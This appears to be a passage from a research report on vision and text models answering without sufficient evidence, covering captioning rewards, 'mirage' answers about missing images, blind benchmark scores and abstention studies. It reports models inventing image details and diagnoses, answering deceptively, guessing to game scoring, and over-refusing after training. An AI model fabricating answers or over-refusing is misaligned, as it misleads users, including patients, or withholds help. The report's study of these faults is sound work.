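A reader that never guesses creates another problem, because the reward formula then encourages the captioning model to guess. Suppose the captioning model is only 20% sure that a jacket is black. If the caption calls it black, the model earns 0.2 on average for a question about its colour. If the caption leaves the colour out and the reader declines to answer, the model earns nothing. A false statement also scores zero, so the model does best on that question by stating its most likely guess, however unlikely that guess is. With CaptionQA's credit of 0.30 for declining, it would do better to leave the colour out. CapRL's strict prompt may therefore move guesses from the reader to the captioning model, as PromptCap's training could.

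The results on this are mixed. For images, Yang and colleagues report that training raised a measure of factual accuracy from 79.3 to 80.5 and coverage of the image's content from 59.3 to 73.7. For video, they compared captions with reference descriptions. In the table below, recall is the share of the reference's content that the caption includes, and precision is the share of the caption's content that the judge accepts as correct.

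| Video test | Recall before → after training | Precision before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Dream-1K | 33.4 → 45.4 | 89.4 → 82.3 |
| CaReBench, actions | 23.9 → 40.6 | 81.5 → 70.5 |
| CaReBench, objects | 29.9 → 54.8 | 80.3 → 70.6 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the lower precision to longer captions, which contain more small errors and "occasional hallucinations", but also more true details that the references lack. Both explanations are plausible, and we can't tell from the figures how much each contributes. On Dream-1K, the judge was also lenient towards visually plausible details missing from the original references, so it may have marked some guesses as correct.

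The reward also encourages length, since an extra detail may answer a question and rarely lowers the reward. When Yang and colleagues trained without a length penalty, over 30% of the captions ran past the limit and were cut off. Their penalty starts at 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) and reaches its maximum at 3,072. It forces the captioning model to select details, but it penalizes true and false details of the same length equally.

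*BalCapRL*, a method from Apple, addresses false details more directly by rewarding captions for correctness, coverage of a reference description, and writing quality. It raised CaptionQA scores by up to 9.0 points.

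## Answering when the image is missing altogether (2026)

A user who asks a vision-language model about a photograph may forget to attach it, or the upload may fail. The model should then say that it has no image, but models often describe a photograph anyway and answer from that description. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, call this a *mirage*. It is the extreme case of answering from outside knowledge, because everything the model reports about the picture must come from the question or from stored knowledge.

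### Describing a picture that isn't there

Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images, ten in each of 20 categories such as chest X-rays, circuit diagrams and handwriting. They sent the questions without any images to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 then checked whether each response mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. A response that did neither counted as a mirage. On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time.

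The invented details were often specific. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro gave "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas. When asked to name the object in an astronomical picture, Gemini 3 Pro described Mars and its polar ice cap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the Moon, and GPT-4.1 described Saturn.

Instructing models to rely on visual evidence made mirages more common. When Asadi and colleagues added "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data", a typical instruction in tests of such models, most of them produced mirages 90–100% of the time. The instruction implies that there is evidence, and the models answered as if there were. The companies' own chat apps detected the missing image more often, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" to the message largely removed that advantage. Because that line is false, the user is partly to blame for the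 resulting answer.

The same line opened a prompt that asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a medical image and give a diagnosis. Asadi and colleagues ran it 200 times for each of five kinds of image. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the model named a disease more often than it answered "normal", and the diseases included heart attacks and melanoma. The best guess from stored knowledge about moles in general would be "harmless". The model's answers are closer to what one would expect of moles that people photograph and ask about.

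### OpenAI's tests with the charts removed

OpenAI had measured this fault in its own models before *Mirage* appeared. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test in which OpenAI removed all the charts from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. The earlier model o3 responded deceptively 87% of the time, and GPT-5 with reasoning turned on did so 9% of the time. OpenAI's launch announcement describes these responses as confident answers about images that did not exist. The improvement probably came from training. OpenAI had removed important content, such as images, from some training requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do the task.

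It did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December, gives these rates for the next two models:

| Charts removed | GPT-5.1 Thinking (%) | GPT-5.2 Thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Strict output format | 34.3 | 88.8 |
| Lenient output format | 34.1 | 54.0 |

OpenAI attributes part of the increase to prompts such as "Only output an integer", which don't allow the model to say that the chart is missing. GPT-5.2 followed the format instead of declining to answer. But the format made no difference to GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5.1 even when the format was lenient, so the newer model had also become more willing to answer without a chart. The overall rate of deception in real ChatGPT traffic fell from 7.7% to 1.6% over the same period, so a general measure can improve while this fault gets worse.

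OpenAI's more recent safety tests are less specific about missing images. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives estimated rates of deceptive behaviour in conversations typical of ordinary use, where missing images are presumably rare. It also reports that in health conversations GPT-5.4 was worse than GPT-5.2 at asking for context when information might be missing. The vision tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) use forbidden requests that combine text with an image. They measure whether the response is safe, but not whether the model notices that an image is absent.

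### Test scores without the pictures

Newer models can score well on visual questions without the images, as GPT-3 did without captions in the PICa experiments. Asadi and colleagues tested four models on six benchmarks with and without the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their scores when the images or videos were removed. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks, with medical benchmarks near the top.

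These ratios include lucky guesses. One benchmark, VQA-RAD, consisted entirely of yes/no questions about medical scans. A model that scored 80% with the scans and guessed at random without them would keep 62.5% of its score. The prompts also ruled out declining to answer. Those for the multiple-choice tests included the instruction "You MUST select exactly one answer."

For three of the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues also give the number of questions that each of three models answered correctly without images, which allows a closer look:

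| Correct without → with images (%) | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 44 → 62 | 45 → 64 | 32 → 69 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 44 → 66 | 49 → 66 | 38 → 78 |
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 48 → 76 | 50 → 68 | 45 → 81 |

Random choice would give 20–25%, so all the blind scores are above chance. But by these counts, Gemini 3 Pro kept only about half of its score without the images, and on the first two benchmarks the images added more than it had scored blind. This doesn't fit Asadi and colleagues' statement that the blind score was larger than the gain for every model and benchmark, though the counts may come from a separate run. The counts suggest that a newer model can depend more on images than an older one from the same company.

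Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without the image, which left about a quarter of each benchmark. On the remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, below the roughly 20% expected from random choice. Some fall was inevitable, because the removal also discards questions that a model guessed correctly but could have answered from the image, but this does not easily explain a score below chance. GPT-5.1 had answered all the remaining questions incorrectly without the images, and it probably often gave the same wrong answers with them.

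Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On a held-out test, it beat all the leading vision-language models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. It had learned which options tend to be right in ReXVQA's questions, not how to diagnose patients without seeing their X-rays. The radiologists hadn't practised on 100,000 of these questions, and presumably neither had most of the other models, so the result discredits the benchmark more than the models that scored lower. It also shows that a model can score well without images even when no test answers have leaked, since Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA and was trained on separate questions.

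### Telling the model that the image is missing

In one experiment, Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the same questions under two conditions, both without images. In the first, the prompt read as though an image were there. In the second, it added, "However, the image has been removed for this question", and asked the model to take its best guess and write down its reason. Accuracy was lower with the second prompt on all three benchmarks in the table above. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 scored higher with the first prompt in 23 of the 30 subjects and with the second in five, with two ties. If the prompts worked equally well, a split that uneven would occur only about once in a thousand times.

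Asadi and colleagues conclude that the model reasons cautiously from the question's text when told to guess, but that when it assumes an image is present, it also draws on unidentified patterns in the questions and invents an image to match. They acknowledge that they inferred this from the scores and did not observe the mechanism.

Leaked test data could produce a similar result. The prompts in both conditions named the benchmark. In a separate check, naming it raised Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy, which suggests that the model was trained on material from the benchmark. Both conditions used the same questions, so leakage alone can't explain a difference between them. But a model may recall a memorised answer more easily when the prompt looks like an ordinary test, and an unusual extra sentence could interfere with that recall.

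Caution is another possible explanation. A model told that the image is missing may decline to answer despite the instruction, or choose the least committal option, and either would lower its score even if its knowledge were unchanged. The extra sentence also both announced the missing image and asked for a reason. A third prompt that only announced the missing image would help to separate these effects, as would a repeat with other models.

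The experiment establishes that the wording matters, but not why. The result is still important for measuring blind baselines, because the usual way to find questions that don't need the image is to tell a model to guess, and for GPT-5.1 this would have missed some of them. The filters in CaptionQA and CapRL could have the same weakness if their prompts state that the evidence is missing.

### One fault or two?

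In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suspected that a model can receive an image and still answer as if it hadn't, so they looked for mirages in a model's internal activity when the image was present. They ran each question with and without its image on two open models, Ovis2.5-2B and the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B. They labelled the response with the image "mirage-like" if the two runs gave the same answer and used very similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model, when run without the image, had said it couldn't answer.

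These labels are rough, since an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the image.

Ben-Levi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times so that the wording would not reveal the labels. When one version produced a mirage-like response and another did not, they kept one such pair per question, with the same image and almost the same wording. They then trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict the label from the numbers passing through the model's layers. On radiology questions, the basic probe was right 75% of the time for Ovis and 72% for Qwen, compared with 50% by chance.

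If mirages use different vocabulary, a probe could succeed by picking up the words of the response. As a control, Ben-Levi and colleagues trained a Naive Bayes classifier, which uses only the text of the response and weighs how often each word occurs under each label. It scored 62% for Ovis and 59% for Qwen on the same kind of pairs, so the probes detected something that word counts missed. Without the pairing, the control scored as high as 82% and often beat the basic probe, which shows how much the pairing was needed. The margin was small on MedXpertQA, where the probe for Ovis scored 68.0% and the control 66.7%. A classifier that took account of word order might score higher than this control.

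Another kind of probe, which used the change in the model's activity when the image was added, reached 97% on the radiology questions. The labels also came from comparing the model's behaviour with and without the image, which makes this score less impressive.

Ben-Levi and colleagues argue that mirages have two causes. One is *textual bias*, where the model answers from clues in the question without using any visual information. The other is a *spurious image*, where the question has too few clues to answer from but evokes a typical picture, and the model forms an internal representation of that picture and answers from it. Improving the questions would help with textual bias but not with spurious images.

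Their evidence is indirect. The probes worked best on the radiology questions, which they take as a sign that one mechanism dominates there and that two are mixed in the other benchmarks. According to GPT-5-mini, 98% of the questions behind the mirage-like radiology responses need the image, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. They also calculated how much the question text raises the probability that Ovis gives the correct answer a*:

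log p(a* | question) − log p(a* | "What is the answer?").

The average was 1.20 for MMMU-Pro and 0.30 for MedXpertQA, but −0.41 for the radiology questions, where the text made the correct answer less likely. The model therefore doesn't seem to have simply gotten its radiology answers from the question text.

However, one of their own tests went against the two-cause account. If mixing two mechanisms makes the probes less accurate, then training the probes only on questions that need the image, or only on those that don't, should raise their accuracy. It stayed at about 60%. Ben-Levi and colleagues respond that a model may need the image for different questions than people do. They call their account a hypothesis and say that testing it would require changing the model's internal activity and observing its answers. ParamMute does this for stored knowledge in a text-only model.

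### Why training permits it

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (October 2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way these models learn. Training lowers a *loss*, a number that is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Take the best possible model that uses the image V and the best possible one that sees only the question Q. The difference between their average losses is

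H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer A, and I is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If the image adds little, a model that ignores it has nearly the minimum loss.

If 60% of the raincoats from the first section are yellow, 25% red and 15% green, a model that ignores the picture and answers with those probabilities has a loss of 0.94 nats, while one that identifies the colour perfectly has a loss of zero. If 95% of bananas are yellow and the rest green, the gap is only 0.20 nats. A low loss is therefore poor evidence that a model uses images. The argument doesn't show that models end up ignoring them, because training can still close a small gap.

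Ahmed and colleagues also argue that ordinary training data always pairs a question with its image, so the loss does not depend on what the model does without one. They assume, but do not derive, that when the image is missing, the model behaves as if it were averaging over the images that usually come with such a question. This would explain the alarming diagnoses, since people collect medical images that show something noteworthy.

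In a test of how much questions give away, five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, received 4,751 questions from ten benchmarks without the images. At least one model was right on 46.1% of them, but using five models raises the chance that at least one guesses correctly. On multiple-choice questions, five independent random guessers would produce at least one correct answer 69.9% of the time, compared with 61.0% for the models. The result for open-ended questions, which have no list of options and aren't yes/no, is more informative. At least one of the five models was right on 17.5% of those.

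The results also vary greatly by benchmark. Seeing the image raised average accuracy by 77 percentage points on questions about scanned documents, but by only about one point on MedXpertQA. When the image was missing, the models declined to answer 43% of the document questions and 3% of those in MedXpertQA. They were therefore most likely to decline where they most needed the image. This pattern almost disappears among questions of the same format, though, so the models may be more likely to answer when a question lists options.

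### Training on blank and wrong images

Ahmed and colleagues' remedy adds the examples that the training data lacked. They showed the model each of 3,000 questions four times: with the right image, with a black one, with a wrong image of the same kind (another chest X-ray, say) and with a wrong image of a different kind. They trained it to give the usual answer when the image was right and to refuse in the other three cases. In an earlier stage, they had trained the model to match questions with their images.

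They applied this to ten open models, repeating some with different random seeds, for 15 runs in all. The mirage rate on black and wrong images combined fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. On MMStar, a benchmark they had not trained on, it fell from 38.0% to 5.2%.

The judge, GPT-5.5, mostly worked from captions of the images, so it was itself the kind of text-only reader this report covers. When Ahmed and colleagues gave it the images for 12,000 responses, it reached the same verdict on 97.9% of them. It overcounted mirages compared with human labelers. For one model, human labels suggest that the mirage rate fell from 39% to 12%, while the judge found a fall from 45% to 14%.

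They also trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different mixtures of examples, using only the second stage:

| Training examples | Mirages, black image (%) | Mirages, wrong image, same kind (%) | Mirages, wrong image, different kind (%) | Refusals, right image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
| Right images only | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Right and black images | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
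| Right images, plus unanswerable questions | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 0.4 |
| All four kinds | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |

The second row supports the paper's diagnosis better than the mathematics does. A little more training on ordinary examples, all of which end in an answer, nearly eliminated the model's ability to decline. In the third row, the model learned to refuse only narrowly, declining every time the image was black but still answering when the image was the wrong one. Neither examples of refusing unanswerable questions about the right image nor LRV-Instruction, the earlier dataset of misleading questions, helped much. LRV-Instruction left the overall rate at 74%.

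The last column shows that training also made the models refuse more questions whose image was good. Over four full runs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused between 3.5% and 25.0% of these questions, up from 2.6% before training, and the runs with the fewest mirages refused the most. In one run with InternVL3-8B, the figure reached 44%. Instructing the original Qwen model to decline when appropriate cut mirages to 7.0% but led it to refuse 38.0% of the questions with good images. A comparable trained version did somewhat better, with 6.0% mirages and 29.2% refusals. Demanding a direct answer doubled the original model's mirage rate to 90% but hardly affected the trained model's.

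### From no evidence to too little

A missing image is an easier problem than an incomplete caption. Software can check for an attachment before it calls the model, and if there is none, the model should decline every question about the picture. A caption always gives the reader some information, so the reader may have to answer one question and decline the next from the same text, as with PICa's snowboarder and his jacket.

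The rates from missing-image tests don't carry over to captions either. CaptionQA's reader seldom answered when the caption was empty, but it could decline and had no reason to expect a picture. The prompt's influence does seem to carry over. Models are less likely to decline when the prompt sets a strict answer format or is written as if the evidence were present, and test designers use both kinds of prompt with captions too.

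Of Ahmed and colleagues' conditions, the wrong image of the same kind is most like an inadequate caption, because it looks like relevant evidence but lacks the needed fact. Training also helped least in this condition. In the four full runs with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mirages fell from 73.9% to 0.4% on black images, but only from 37.5% to 24.4% on wrong images of the same kind. A model that has learned to notice an empty caption may therefore be little better at noticing an incomplete one. More encouragingly, the trained model refused more often as the researchers gradually blurred the right image, so it can respond to worsening evidence as well as missing evidence. They did not test whether it refused the particular questions that the blur had made unanswerable.

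The two faults can also combine. If an image fails to reach a captioning model, the model may confidently caption a picture that doesn't exist. A text-only reader could not detect this, and a perfectly faithful reader would base every answer on the false caption.

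## Text-only questions when the passage lacks the answer

In text-only question answering, a passage can be about the right subject but lack the answer, much as a caption can omit a detail. This happens in many commercial systems, which search a collection of documents and pass the results to a language model, because the search can miss the relevant page. The theory of why models answer anyway starts from a simpler case, in which the model gets a question and no passage.

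### Questions with no passage

When a question comes without supplied context, faithfulness to a source doesn't apply. The model should answer from stored knowledge, and a hallucination is a false claim about the world. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

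Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work one out, and most people's birthdays appear in the text rarely or never. The researchers use a statistical rule that the share of facts occurring exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how often the next fact will be one the sample lacks. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

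The colour of a snowboarder's jacket is almost as arbitrary as a person's birthday, but it is far easier to guess correctly. A guessed birthday is right only about once in 365 tries.

In the second stage, developers refine the model and judge it by its test scores. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A best guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, while declining to answer scores zero, so guessing never lowers the expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for declining. Adding a search tool doesn't remove the incentive, because a guess can still earn points when the search fails.

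The argument shows what a model trained to maximise such scores would do, but not how much of the guessing in real models comes from this cause.

### Charging for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question state a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model that answers with probability p of being right then scores, on average,

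p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for this case, which is a slip.) A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 by answering, while one that is 60% sure loses 0.6 and should decline. CaptionQA's partial credit for declining works in a similar way, but with a threshold of only 30% for four-option questions.

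Published results show how much such a penalty could change a ranking. For *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a set of tests from Google, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had models answer 2,104 factual questions from memory. To make the test hard, they used only questions that five open models had all failed. In the table below, the "wrong" column is the remainder, so it includes any answers the grader couldn't classify. The last column gives the total per 100 questions with the three-point penalty applied.

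| Model | Correct (%) | Declined (%) | Wrong (%) | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 1.4 | 22.2 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 1.9 | 34.9 | −42 |
| o3 | 57.0 | 1.9 | 41.1 | −66 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 13.3 | 31.0 | −37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.5 | 14.0 | 55.5 | −136 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.6 | 16.4 | −33 |

o3 ranks just above GPT-5 by accuracy but well below it with the penalty. The penalty also moves GPT-5 mini from last place to second, because it declined two thirds of the questions. A program that declined every question would score zero and beat every model here except Gemini 3 Pro. Nobody had told the models about a penalty, so they had no reason to avoid guessing, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the question to state the threshold.

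A penalty of this kind discourages false answers but not unsupported ones. In the earlier motorcyclist example, a reader that is 80% sure of a helmet clears the 75% threshold and should answer "helmet", even though the caption doesn't mention what is on his head. To discourage that answer, the grader would have to count it as wrong even when the man is wearing a helmet.

### Relevant passages and sufficient ones

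Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, studied what models do when a passage does not answer the question. They call a passage *sufficient* for a question if its information supports a plausible answer. Two members of the team, Rashtchian and Juan (2025), give an example in their summary, *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*. The model is asked to name the famous laboratory whose room 404, according to the question, gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient, while one that explains what a 404 error is and why it occurs is relevant but insufficient.

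The supported answer doesn't have to be true. The story about CERN is probably a legend, but the passage would still be sufficient.

The definition also allows inference from general knowledge, but only when that knowledge makes the answer almost certain. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. If the passage adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient, since no train runs from Texas to France. In the raincoat example, the definition would allow inferring the wet pavement but not the umbrella.

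Joren and colleagues needed an automatic rater to apply the rule at scale. People first labelled 115 pairs of questions and passages. Many of the passages were closely related to the question but didn't have enough information to answer it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then labelled the same pairs, given one solved example and instructions to break the question into steps, look for hidden assumptions and answer each step before deciding. It matched the human labels 93% of the time, without being given the correct answers. Checking whether the passage contained the correct answer matched them 81% of the time.

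They used this rater on three sets of questions. FreshQA has questions about facts that change over time, paired with web pages that people chose. HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two standard benchmarks, mostly require combining facts from several documents. About 77% of the FreshQA passages contained sufficient evidence, compared with only about 45% of those for HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

### Correct, declined and wrong answers

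The clearest results come from the 115 pairs that people labelled, of which 63 had sufficient passages and 52 did not. Each cell gives the percentages of correct, declined and wrong answers, in that order.

| Model | Sufficient passage | Insufficient passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
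| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6 |

All four models declined much more often when the passage was insufficient, so they detect missing evidence to some extent. They still answered between 38% and 50% of those questions. Claude was the most cautious when the passage was sufficient but made more than twice as many errors as GPT-4o when it wasn't. However, the groups are so small that one answer shifts a figure by about two points.

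When the passage lacked sufficient evidence, models answered correctly far more often on the three larger sets than on the 115 pairs. GPT-4o answered 61% of such questions correctly on MuSiQue and 60% on HotpotQA. The 115 pairs were harder to answer from memory because Joren and colleagues had chosen questions that depended on the passage.

Adding passages also made models decline to answer less often. Claude declined 84.1% of questions without any passage and 52% with passages of both kinds. Gemini's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable because many of the passages contained the answer, so the rate of wrong answers is a better measure of whether passages do harm.

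### When a passage is worse than none

Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, an open model from Google, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly when given no passage and 66.1% wrongly when given an insufficient one. The first figure covers all the questions, while the second covers only those whose passages were insufficient, and those questions may be harder.

The difference in questions can't explain the whole rise in Gemma's error rate. Even if all its wrong answers without a passage were on questions whose passages were insufficient, its error rate on those questions would have been at most 18% (10.2/0.554) on MuSiQue, where 55% of the passages were insufficient, and at most 45% on FreshQA, where insufficient passages were rarest. Both limits are well below its 66.1% error rate with insufficient passages, so Gemma answered wrongly more often with an insufficient passage than with none.

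The same doesn't hold for every model. Mistral 7B, a smaller open model, already guessed often without a passage and got 63.6% of MuSiQue questions wrong. With passages, both sufficient and insufficient, it got 59.4% wrong. On HotpotQA, its errors fell from 60.4% to 44.2%. These totals could hide some harm from the insufficient passages, but the model seldom declined to begin with, so passages couldn't make it decline much less often.

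Joren and colleagues suggest that any contextual information may make a model more confident. This could happen in at least two ways. The passage may supply candidates, such as a list of actors when the question asks for a name, and the model may accept one as good enough. The layout of the prompt may also imply that the answer is there, much as the wording of a prompt affected models that had received no image. Giving the model a passage on an unrelated subject would help separate these two effects, because it would keep the layout but offer few believable candidates.

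A caption can supply candidates in the same way, as the motorcyclist's caption does with "helmet".

### Right answers from insufficient passages

Across the three larger sets, the strongest models were right on 35–62% of questions with insufficient passages. Joren and colleagues sorted these answers into eight types:

- *Yes/no questions*, which a model can get right half the time by luck.
- *Questions with few options*, such as which of two bands has more members.
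- *Fragments*, where the model infers a missing link. A passage says that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, and the model has to infer that the game "Mickey's Safari in Letterland" belongs to the Mickey Mouse series.
- *Partial information*, where the model recalls a missing fact. A passage names the actresses in a film, and the model has to know which role one of them played in a television series.
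- *Too many steps*, such as comparing lists of cycling races and winners year by year.
- *Ambiguous questions*, where the model picks the intended meaning.
- *Rating errors*, either about the passage or about the answer.
- *Facts the model already knew*, which it could have given with no passage.

They think the last type accounts for most of the right answers. It can't account for all of them, because some remained after they removed every question the model could answer without a passage.

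These types differ a lot in how faithful they are. The answer about the television role resembles GPT-3's answer of "1804" for the invention of the train, since the passage identifies a person and the model adds a stable fact about her. A lucky "yes" is more like the example of the white bedroom walls. A test that checks only whether the passage was sufficient and the answer correct would group both kinds of answer together.

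### Deciding when to answer

Joren and colleagues decide when a model should decline to answer by combining the rater's label with the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Declining whenever the rater labels a passage insufficient would be simpler, but it would discard many correct answers. To get the estimate from open models, they sample 20 answers per question and have the model judge its answers repeatedly. For commercial models, where so many queries would cost too much, they ask the model for its two most likely answers and a probability for each.

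A simple statistical model, logistic regression, then uses both signals to estimate the risk that an answer will be wrong, and the system declines to answer if that risk is above a chosen limit. Because this step happens outside the language model, users can set a strict limit for medicine and a loose one for creative work.

Adding the sufficiency label raised accuracy on the answered questions by 2–10% compared with using confidence alone. The largest gain, just over 10%, was for Gemma on HotpotQA when it answered only the questions where its confidence was highest. Gemini gained over 5% on the same dataset when it answered about 70% of the questions. The label did not improve accuracy for Gemma on MuSiQue.

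The method suits a user who wants true answers from any source, because it allows a confident answer from stored knowledge even when the passage doesn't support it. For a caption reader that must report only what is in the caption, the simple rule that Joren and colleagues rejected is a better fit, because the correct answers it discards mostly come from outside knowledge.

Training worked less well. After Mistral 7B was trained on 2,000 HotpotQA questions with their correct answers, it never declined to answer, and its error rate rose from 44.2% to 56.6%. When 400 of the answers, all for insufficient passages, were replaced with "I don't know", the model still declined only 2% of the time, compared with 9.2% before any training. This is probably because about 56% of the passages in that question set were insufficient, so roughly 700 of the 2,000 examples still taught the model to give an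 answer that the passage lacked. GPT-4's guesses in LLaVA's training data had much the same effect.

*Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a system that keeps searching until it has sufficient context. A model that reads only a caption has no further text to search, but a system that kept the image could look at it again.

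### Naming what is missing

Judging yes or no whether a passage contains enough information to answer a question works best when the answer is a name or date, which the passage either states or doesn't. Questions that ask why something happened are harder to judge this way. In *Knowing What's Missing*, Jain and Garimella (2025) first have a model identify what information is missing and then check whether the passage really lacks it.

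A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, reads the question and passage five times and each time describes what it would still need to know. A program picks the description most similar in meaning to the others. GPT-4o then looks for that information in the passage, which counts as sufficient only if GPT-4o finds it. Jain and Garimella use five attempts because single ones were unreliable. For example, one passage reported that Metallica's earnings rose to $43.1 million in 2004 thanks to a tour. The model once judged that the passage gave the tour's earnings and once that it didn't.

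They compared this with asking GPT-4o directly, using Joren and colleagues' instructions. The figures are the percentages of passages that each method classified correctly.

| Question set | Direct judgement | Naming the gap first | With a stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news | 63.9 | 78.8 | – |
| Reddit posts | 59.5 | 69.7 | – |
| MuSiQue (answerable questions) | 64.9 | 71.9 | – |
| HotpotQA | 84.0 | 85.2 | – |
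| SQuAD v2 | 82.9 | 69.5 | 84.1 |
| FaithEval | 78.1 | 57.6 | 90.2 |

The method helped most on open-ended questions about news and Reddit posts. It did much worse on SQuAD v2 and FaithEval until Jain and Garimella told GPT-4o to accept only explicit matches. They say these two datasets require literal answers, whereas the original check allowed reasonable inferences.

One of their FaithEval examples supports that account. The question is what teachers are at high risk of. The test's makers had removed a sentence about burnout, but the passage still listed stress among teachers' occupational hazards, so "stress" is a fair answer. In another example, the question is who owns the rail lines in the Australian state of Victoria. The removed text said that the government does. The check wrongly used a list of train operators as evidence that the operators own the lines, and a stricter rule correctly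 rejected that inference.

The high FaithEval score also needs careful interpretation, because Jain and Garimella used only that benchmark's unanswerable questions, so labeling every passage insufficient would score 100%. On SQuAD v2, which also includes answerable questions, the stricter check was barely better than asking directly.

Before testing, they removed every question that GPT-4o could answer without a passage. This removed 69% of the HotpotQA questions, a higher blind baseline than those GPT-3 reached on questions about photographs.

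### Removing the correct option

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, replaced the correct option in 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose that option 38.2% of the time and GPT-5 19.2%; otherwise they picked a wrong answer. GPT-5 was more accurate on the original questions, answering 82.8% correctly against GPT-4o's 78.4%.

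The question's text was unchanged, so no clinical information was missing, and the result doesn't show that the stronger model was worse at noticing missing evidence. A doctor who knew the answer would say that it wasn't on the list, and might hesitate to choose an option meaning that the question contained too little information. Choosing a wrong treatment is still an error, but the experiment tests how a model handles a faulty set of options more than whether it can tell that a passage is incomplete.

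GPT-5 guessed more often than GPT-4o on the altered questions but was less sure of its guesses. It gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of at least 80% on 18.6% of these questions, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o. Users would see this difference only if they were shown the models' confidence as well as the chosen letter.

In a second experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues left the correct option in place and warned the models that clinical details might be incomplete. Accuracy and confidence hardly changed. The researchers see this as a failure to respond to uncertainty, though keeping the same answer was reasonable when no details were actually missing.

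### Reasoning and the habit of answering

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. The questions fall into six groups, including false premises, outdated information and matters of opinion. The group most like an incomplete caption is "underspecified context", where the question would have an answer if the supplied text included more information. In one example, the question is how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but the dog's weight is missing. They made some of the datasets by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary mathematics and science problems.

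Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at declining to answer. Results varied widely by dataset, from almost perfect on questions that nobody can answer to almost zero on a medical dataset with missing patient details.

They also compared two *reasoning models*, which write out their thinking before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from. After reasoning training, the models correctly declined to answer 24% less often on average, and the rate fell even in mathematics and science, which the training covered. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. They expressed doubt more often in their written reasoning than in their final answers, so some of the failures occurred after the model had detected a problem. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can internally recognise that a problem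 is unsolvable but fail to decline.

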